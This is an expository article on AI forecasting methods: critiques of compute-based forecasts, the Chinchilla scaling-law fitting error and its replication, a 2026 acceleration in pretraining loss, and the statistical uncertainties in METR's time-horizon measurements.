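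Alexander writes that Epoch AI's numbers alone move the model's forecast to 2030, but in Crox's results they move it only to late 2034. The rest of the shift depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence and calls the more debatable of the two changes. If the true figure were 0.25%, the requirement would be much higher and the date later. The growth rates come from data, but the new requirement depends on a guess about how useful the AI systems of 2024 were, which replaces the earlier guess about brains.

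### A scaling law in place of the brain

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed another way to estimate the requirement, called the Direct Approach. It uses the scaling laws of language models, instead of biology, to bound the computation needed.

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. A typical scaling law has the form

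$$L(C) = E + kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is training computation and $E$ is the part of human text that no model could predict. The remaining gap, $L-E$, measures how much the model's idea of human text differs from the real thing. It is also the rate at which an ideal reader gathers evidence about whether a person or the model wrote a passage. To become confident at odds of 20 to 1, that reader needs about $\ln 20/(L-E)$ tokens. With a gap of 0.01 this is 300 tokens, and with a gap of 0.001 it is 3,000.

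If an ideal reader can't tell a model's work from an expert's over the length of a whole scientific paper, the model could replace the expert on that kind of task. The compute used to train it must therefore be enough to automate the task. Less compute might also be enough, since a system can be useful even when its work is easy to tell from an expert's, so the method gives an upper bound on the compute required.

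The approach avoids biological comparisons, but a forecaster still has to assume a good deal. The curve must hold far beyond the largest model anyone has trained, and small differences in the exponent matter. Passing as human over a text ten times as long takes 6.7 orders of magnitude more computation if $\alpha$ is 0.15, but 5 if it is 0.2. (The best-known such curve, the Chinchilla scaling law, turned out to contain a fitting error.) Loss measurements also don't determine how long the indistinguishable work must be or how to spread probability over requirements below the bound, so the forecaster has to choose both.

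Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* turns the bound into dates by adding projections of investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, all of which users can adjust. Cotra's forecast depends on the same trends, so a mistake in one would affect both forecasts. Epoch AI presents the output as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation would predict.

### Whether computation is the constraint

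Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, raised the most basic objection in a sympathetic summary, *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He pointed out that buying the computation is not enough to train a model. A developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the task. Arranging those attempts might be prohibitively hard for a task such as doing original science.

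Data could be another limit. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 update noted that her median model needed 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens. The usual answers were that developers could use audio, video and human feedback, and could accept less efficient training. A commenter on the original draft argued that her framework could handle the problem anyway, because anyone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with a trend in data collection. That is true, but the forecaster must then estimate a new trend, and Cotra's experience with algorithms shows how wrong such an estimate can be.

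The evidence so far supports her on this point. In his retrospective, Alexander attributes most of the improvement since 2020 to more computation and to algorithms that use it better. A different constraint could still appear nearer to transformative AI.

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant, arguing that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones first. Karnofsky agreed, for similar reasons, that the forecast was probably too late, but he kept his own dates close to Cotra's to be cautious. In 2026, Alexander concluded that no such new paradigm had appeared, but that Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI well before 2050.

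The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that all the detail about brains hid a reliance on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computation. Hardware prices turned out to be among Cotra's better inputs, but Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing that she had put little work into her algorithmic forecast.

According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman's main criticism was of the "ecumenical" way Cotra combined the anchors. In a discussion of the review, a reader described the alternative of weighting each estimate by its precision, as in the doubling-time example earlier. Suppose two anchors have medians of $10^{32}$ and $10^{37}$, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. Precision weighting gives $10^{34.5}$ with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is narrower than either anchor and centred on a value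 that is fairly unlikely under both. This method suits independent measurements of one quantity. Cotra's anchors are closer to rival theories, most of which must be wrong, so a weighted mixture is better because the forecast stays wide enough to reflect their disagreement.

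## The Chinchilla scaling law: a fit that stopped too early

Methods like the Direct Approach depend on the fitted constants of a scaling law, and the best-known set of constants was wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports these constants from a DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. The team trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and was trained with the same amount of computation on a quarter of the data.

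### The equation and the fitting procedure

The team estimated the best balance in three ways. Two of them compared training runs directly, holding either the model size or the compute budget fixed. The third fitted a single equation to all the runs:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of training, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and finite data. $A$ and $B$ set how large those terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

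Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed budget $C$ a developer can only have a larger model by using less data. Minimising $L$ under that constraint gives

$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{a},\qquad D_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{1-a},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If the two exponents are equal, $a$ is 0.5 and size and data should grow at the same rate.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the five constants by applying a Huber penalty to $r$, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured loss for each run. The penalty equals $r^2/2$ when $|r|$ is no larger than a threshold $\delta$, which they set at 0.001, and $\delta(|r|-\delta/2)$ when it is larger. The penalty for large errors therefore grows linearly instead of quadratically, which limits the effect of a few odd runs on the fit. No formula gives the constants that minimise this penalty, so a numerical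 optimiser has to start from a guess and adjust it until further steps bring almost no improvement. The team ran their optimiser from a grid of 4,500 starting points, then used a bootstrap to get confidence intervals.

### Reading 245 training runs off a chart

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, four researchers at Epoch AI (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to repeat the third method. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed part of it from a scatter plot in the DeepMind paper. The position of each dot gave a model's size and training compute, and its colour gave the loss. They converted the PDF into a format that lists the coordinates and colour of every dot, then matched the colours to the 256 shades in the chart's legend. This gave each loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, excluded five in which large models had seen very little data, and fitted the same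 equation to the other 240.

| | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.4 | 1293 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| $a$ | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 | |

The refit changed the floor and the data exponent by about four standard errors each. It also agreed with the other two methods and with the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind had used to train Chinchilla. The original fit implied that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on much more data.

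For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the two sets of constants predict losses of 1.92 and 1.97, a difference of less than 3%. The predictions diverge much more when a forecaster extrapolates. If the Direct Approach requires a loss within 0.001 of the floor, the computation needed is about $10^{39}$ FLOP with the original constants and about $10^{36}$ with the corrected ones. At the growth rates in Cotra's report, that thousandfold difference amounts to more than seven years.

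### Why the intervals were so narrow

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a confidence interval for $a$ of 0.454 to 0.455. In the replication, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the equation to 4,000 resampled copies of their data and got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, fifty times the width of the original. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required 2,500 times as many training runs, or about 600,000, whereas DeepMind probably had between 400 and 500.

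After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the DeepMind paper, explained the cause. The team had averaged the Huber penalty over the runs instead of adding it up. The same constants minimise both the sum and the average, but the average is hundreds of times smaller, and so is the improvement from each step. Suppose an optimiser stops once a step improves its target by less than one millionth. With 400 runs, a step that lowers the sum by 0.0002 lowers the average by only half a millionth, so the optimiser stops before it reaches the minimum.

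The bootstrap refits also stopped too early, close to where they had started, so different resampled datasets gave almost identical exponents. The interval for $a$ was narrow almost entirely because the optimiser had moved so little, so its width was a poor measure of how well the data determined $a$.

Another, simpler mistake was rounding $\beta$ to 0.28 in the paper, when a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. With 100 billion tokens, this inflates the data term by 13%. The rounding accounts for most of the printed equation's poor fit to the recovered data, although the unrounded version still fits significantly worse than the refit.

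### Checks that would have caught it

When a paper reports an exponent to within 0.001 from a few hundred noisy training runs, the quickest check, which requires no data, is to ask how many runs that precision would take.

Using several starting points is standard advice, and the DeepMind team used thousands, but picking the best of many unfinished runs doesn't show that any of them has finished. A better test is to check whether the best runs end at the same constants, much as R-hat compares independent chains in a Bayesian fit. Another is to restart the optimiser from its own answer with a stopping tolerance a hundred times tighter. If the constants move, the first run had not converged. Refitting with the sum of the losses instead of their average would have exposed this fault immediately.

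Plotting the residuals, the differences between predicted and measured losses, would have revealed the rounding, because the printed equation's residuals were not centred on zero. The plot probably would not have revealed the early stop. With the unrounded constants, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the two sets of residuals no longer looked strikingly different, and they needed a formal likelihood test to tell them apart. The disagreement between 70 and 20 tokens per parameter was a much more visible sign of a problem.

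Even a converged fit leaves considerable uncertainty. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back in, $\beta$ rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and $E$ from 1.82 to 1.89. Both changes are larger than the standard errors in the table, which account for sampling variation but not for the decision to drop five runs. For training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, the refit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

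### Other choices that change the curve

DeepMind's practical advice to increase model size and training data together has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeated the analysis under various perturbations and confirmed it. An influential 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had favoured putting most extra computation into larger models. Its result differed from DeepMind's partly because Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that convert tokens into numbers.

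The fitted constants are less robust than the advice. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of equation, training set-up, evaluation and fitting method can all significantly change the conclusions. Many papers also omit details needed to replicate them. *(Mis)Fitting* includes a reporting checklist but warns that no known set of steps guarantees a good fit.

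A close fit also doesn't guarantee good extrapolation. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla equation with a new one that combines model size and data differently. On one dataset, the two had $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.998, so both accounted for nearly all the variation in loss. The new equation's error was about a third of Chinchilla's on models larger than those in the fit, but the two did about equally badly on the most distant points. In another comparison, two versions of the new equation had $R^2$ values of 0.995 and 0.996, and the one with the higher value had nearly four times the error on the most distant points.

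The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies the idea to scaling laws. A forecaster can therefore learn little from the usual measures of fit about which curve to trust at a thousand times the computation.

### The acceleration of 2026

Even with the right constants, a forecaster still has to predict how fast computation and algorithms will improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published in November 2026, shows how uneven that progress can be. It gives the loss of the company's models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models are below 0.8. (These figures are lower than Chinchilla's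 floor because the floor depends on the text, and code is easier to predict than ordinary prose.)

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Under a standard scaling law, steady growth in compute should produce the opposite pattern. If developers divide their compute optimally, the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between the loss and the floor. The loss therefore falls by less each year as the gap shrinks.

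The equation contains no dates, so the acceleration doesn't refute it. The inputs or the algorithms must have improved much faster than before. How much faster depends on the floor, which OpenAI says it does not know. Suppose the loss was 0.9 when the acceleration began, the floor is 0.6, and the gap between them closes at the rate the corrected constants imply. Effective compute would then have grown about 1.5-fold a year in the slow period and about 18-fold a year in the fast one. With a floor of 0.3, the figures are 1.2-fold and about 4-fold. These estimates also rest on the rough assumption that Chinchilla's exponents apply to another company's code.

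OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power and less to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. On that view, the slow and fast periods are both anomalies, and the fast one should end once the company has caught up. OpenAI's explanation fits this reasonably well, since investments that take years can easily produce results at the same time.

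A forecast depends heavily on which of these readings it uses. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the 2026 rate, more than three years at the earlier rate, and about 14 months at the average rate since GPT-3.5, which is roughly 0.06 a year.

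Part of the bend may also come from the measurement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token rises by about 5%. At GPT-4's loss, that is an increase of 0.045, enough to hide two years of progress at the slow rate. Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. A change of tokenizer in 2024 could make the earlier period look too flat, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026.

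Loss also leaves out much of what makes a finished system capable. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

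## METR's time horizons: what the error bars include and leave out

Many forecasters rely on tests of finished AI systems instead of pretraining loss. The most influential test comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and even that wide interval covers only some of the ways the estimate could be wrong.

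### From test results to a horizon

METR's test suite has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The tasks range from questions that take a person a second to projects that take about 30 hours, and most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can grade all of them.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human times come from paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, who get roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.

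The AI then attempts each task, usually six or eight times, and passes or fails each time. Its speed doesn't count, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for 12 hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR assumes that the chance of success falls along a logistic curve as the logarithm of task length rises:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task and $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t=h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off with length. METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI by maximising

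$$\sum_i w_i\big[S_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-S_i)\ln(1-p(t_i))\big]$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded. The weight $w_i$ is one over the square root of the number of tasks in the family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the curve for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $q$:

$$t_q=h\left(\frac{1}{q}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours and the slope is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is $12\times(1/4)^{1/0.6}$ hours, or about 71 minutes. At this slope, making a task ten times shorter multiplies the odds of success by about four, for example from even odds to four to one.

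The 80% horizon is therefore not measured separately. Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's main authors, points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if an AI gets better at very long tasks, the fitted slope can become shallower and the AI's 80% horizon can fall, even though it is no worse at any task. This matters for forecasts such as Kokotajlo's, which state the requirement for an automated coder as an 80% horizon.

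Time horizons at higher success rates can't be measured yet. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If broken tasks limited every AI's score to 98%, the measured 99% horizon would be zero for all of them.

### What the bootstrap resamples

METR gets its intervals from a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeats the fit on many resampled copies of the results. To make one copy, the program draws 79 task families at random, with replacement, from the 79 available. On average, about 37% of the families are missing from a copy, while others appear twice or more. The program then resamples the tasks within each chosen family and the attempts within each task in the same way, and fits the curve to the result. The 95% interval leaves out the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the horizons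 from these fits.

The program draws whole families because an AI that solves one task in a family will probably solve the others. Drawing all 228 tasks independently would count those successes as separate evidence and make the intervals too narrow.

The interval estimates how much the horizon would have differed if METR had written different tasks of the same kind. That variation is often a factor of two in each direction. METR's Alexander Barry considers it the largest source of uncertainty in the results.

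The bootstrap can only resample tasks METR has already written. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. It published old and new estimates for seven AI systems. Six of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals, but the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 dropped from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below its old lower bound of 4.0. One miss in seven is weak evidence that the intervals are too narrow, but the two suites shared most of their tasks, so their estimates should have agreed better than those from two unrelated suites. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

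The larger suite also made the intervals narrower. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, as the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people successfully on only 5 of those 31 tasks, compared with 6 of the earlier 14. The bootstrap treats every human time as exact, so the intervals shrank even though more of the long tasks now had estimated rather than measured times.

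METR calculates each AI system's interval separately, but all the systems take the same tasks, and a set that happens to be easy for one will tend to be easy for the others. Comparisons between systems are therefore somewhat more precise than the overlap of their intervals suggests. Even so, Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Reaching the end of the task suite

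With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, the curve gives a 37% chance of success at 30 hours, where the task suite ends, so there are no data for the part of the curve below 37%. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and the suite had many tasks both shorter and longer than that.

The upper bound for Opus 4.6 depends on the few hard tasks that it fails. When a resampled set of tasks leaves out several of them, almost nothing pulls the curve down, and the estimated horizon can be very long. This is why the interval is lopsided, with a lower bound a factor of 2.4 below the estimate and an upper bound a factor of 5.5 above it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task might change an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

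The interval from 5 to 66 hours spans about 17 months of progress at 4.6 months per doubling, the rate in the earlier worked example. Forecasters who start from the latest AI system take on all of that uncertainty. They would depend less on any one system if they fitted a trend through many.

Since May 2026, METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable. Longer tasks would help, but at METR's minimum rate of 50 dollars an hour, timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least 8,000 dollars, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs to do it. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were still getting harder to measure.

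### Modelling choices that the intervals leave out

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The software had been maximising the expression above minus a penalty on $\beta^2$, a standard way to keep estimates from becoming extreme, called regularisation. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which made the 50% horizon too long for an AI that passes most of the suite and too short for one that fails most of it. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, which probably explains why Becker remembered 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 when the corrected figure is 12.

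The mistake led Alexander Barry (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, to check how much other modelling choices affected the estimates. The table shows some of his results for Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to these choices because its time horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes Barry reports.

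| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every AI | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

AI systems sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures can distort the logistic curve used to estimate time horizons. Each failure lowers the curve's log-likelihood by $-\ln(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of success. This penalty is 6.9 when $p$ is 99.9% but only 0.7 when $p$ is 50%, so one failure on a very easy task counts about as much as ten at the 50% horizon. Fitting reduces the penalty by making the whole curve shallower. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks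 under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

Uneven results on longer tasks can also distort the fit. The blogger shash42 gives an example in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours.

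Barry tried about ten alternatives, including curves that always leave some chance of failure on easy tasks, curves with thicker tails, and methods that assume no particular formula. Reasonable choices lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

To compare the alternatives, Barry removed one AI's results on one family of tasks, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. Barry repeated this for every family and every AI. Leaving out whole families avoids testing the curve on tasks similar to those used to fit it. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI systems predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each system seems to add more noise than information. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a 50% horizon about 30% below METR's standard figure.

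About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI companies could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Removing these tasks usually changes a 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five demanding machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench rewards optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so the scores are probably genuine, but the drop shows that a few tasks can greatly change the estimate.

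Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, and by the same figures the mean of four attempts would usually be within a factor of about 1.6.

Noise in the recorded task times probably inflates the horizons of the best systems. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so an AI that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. Capping recorded times at eight hours, a crude remedy, lowers recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

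Barry also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". No one can remove the noise from the data, but it is easy to add more and see what happens. If $\lambda$ is the added noise variance as a multiple of what is already there, SIMEX fits

$$h(\lambda)=h(0)\,e^{b\lambda}$$

and then sets $\lambda=-1$ to estimate the horizon without noise. For Opus 4.6, doubling the noise variance multiplied the horizon by about 1.57 on average, so removing the noise should divide it by 1.57, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky, because individual simulations with doubled noise gave anything from no change to a 150% increase. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from nothing to 60%.

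After the noise correction, the curves agreed much more closely, putting Opus 4.6's 50% horizon between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that noise in the human times caused much of the original disagreement. The agreement is weaker evidence that the true figure is about seven hours, because all the corrected estimates share assumptions about the noise.

Barry found that reasonable changes to the analysis generally left the estimate inside METR's interval. But using only private tasks with the noise correction brings the estimate down to 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the interval's lower bound of 5 hours. Nearly all the changes lower the 50% horizon, whereas most of the published interval lies above 12 hours. METR's bootstrap measures scatter around the estimate and can't correct a bias in it.

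These biases make little difference to a forecast that continues a known trend, because cutting the horizon by 40% removes about three quarters of a doubling, or three to four months of progress. They matter more for judging whether progress has sped up, since they mostly affect the newest systems. METR's standard estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's lead would probably have been much smaller.

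### A flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

All the logistic fits assume that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption. The two statisticians, at the University of California, Berkeley, took METR's results for 26 AI systems and used the shared-slope curve as their baseline. In their first model, the odds of success for AI $j$ are

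$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the AI's ability and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. In the baseline, $f$ is a straight line. Here it is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to follow the data, though it can never fall as tasks get longer. Barry had fitted a separate spline to each AI without beating the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one for all 26, which left far fewer numbers to estimate.

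Their second model uses item response theory, the family of methods that examiners use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. Each task gets its own difficulty:

$$\theta_i=f(\log_2 t_i)+\xi_{F(i)}+\varepsilon_i$$

The term $\xi_{F(i)}$ is a shift shared by every task in the family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is specific to task $i$. Two tasks that take people equally long can therefore differ in how hard they are for AI.

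Nguyen and Fithian split the task families into five groups and predicted each group from a model fitted to the other four. They used four scoring rules, such as the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, and weighted the families in three ways. Both new models beat the baseline on all 12 resulting measures. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for the strongest systems the three models nearly coincide. The new curves therefore do little to reduce uncertainty about the horizon of a system like Opus 4.6.

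Replacing METR's straight-line relation between task length and difficulty with the fitted $f$ changes what a horizon means. An AI's horizon is the task length at which difficulty matches its ability. Because $f$ is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, and a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For some of the systems in this range, the new estimates fall outside METR's original 95% intervals, which assumed a straight line.

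Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether repeated runs are independent. If they were, the baseline's probabilities imply that an AI would get the same result on every attempt for about 60% of the tasks it tries. The actual figure was 83%. METR similarly reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's estimated horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon is thus partly an average over tasks an AI reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails.

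Extra attempts at the same task add little information because their results are correlated. If the correlation were 0.6, eight runs would give only about as much information as one and a half independent runs. METR's bootstrap accounts for this by resampling tasks first and then attempts within each task. Narrowing the interval much would require more tasks.

After rescaling, the abilities $\alpha_j$ from the second model match METR's published horizons with an $R^2$ of 0.996, more closely than the model's own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of AI's general ability at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

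The human time assigned to each task still matters for forecasts, because forecasters state their requirements in human time. A horizon of one working year, about 2,000 hours, is six doublings beyond the longest task in the suite, and difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate over that range. If difficulty levels off again, horizons will grow quickly without much gain in ability. If it rises steeply, horizons will barely grow even as AI keeps improving. Intervals calculated from existing tasks can't cover this uncertainty or the choice of growth curve over time.

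### Whose hours, and which tasks

Other critics doubt the human times and the tasks themselves. The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Most of the original suite's tasks taking between a minute and several hours came from a set called HCAST. METR collected the HCAST timings from 140 engineers, recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin estimates that this yielded about three successful timings per task. METR also paid the engineers by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it added bonuses for finishing quickly.

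METR accepts part of this, saying that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs because its contractors lack the background an employee would have. Kwa adds that top engineers would be faster. Other choices lower the estimates. For example, METR ignores failed attempts, and its recorded task lengths would increase if it counted each failure as evidence that the task takes longer than the time spent on it.

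An error that changes every task's length by the same factor would not change the growth rate. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, correcting them would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time the same. The forecast date for reaching a fixed horizon would move later by one doubling time. Kwa argues similarly that because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, even errors that grow with length should have little effect on the long-run trend.

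Errors in task lengths matter more for estimates of recent progress than for the long-run trend. Kwa relays a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging the acceleration of 2025 because most of the long tasks have no measured completion times. If METR had estimated those tasks at twice their true length, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall by half, to 6 hours. This would remove one of the fourteen doublings since GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, but also one of the fewer than four since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out only a year before Opus 4.6.

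Witkin's objection to the tasks is harder to answer with statistics. The tasks are self-contained, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and none involves working with anyone else. METR scored its original tasks for "messiness", meaning how many of the untidy features of real work they had, and no AI system of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

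Witkin also worries that AI systems have seen the answers, since about a third of the HCAST task families he could check have public solutions. Barry's test using only private tasks is reassuring for most systems, but it doesn't fully settle the question because Witkin counts more tasks as exposed than Barry removed.

Kwa accepts much of the criticism that METR's tasks are unrealistic and adds other concerns. METR mostly writes tasks that AI can't do yet but might be able to do within a year or two, which could bias the selection. Companies can also train AI on any task that a program can grade, so such tasks tend to overstate its ability. Horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa still defends the growth rate on software and research tasks, while Witkin doubts that the benchmark shows much of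 substance. The growth rate can be accurate despite a large gap between tests and real work, as long as the gap stays about the same size.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence about that gap, giving success rates for AI agents on the company's own research tasks. In October 2026, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through the middle of those two ranges crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below the horizons on METR's tests. Part of the difference may come from how task length is measured, since work that takes an hour for someone who knows the company's code could take METR's contractors much longer.

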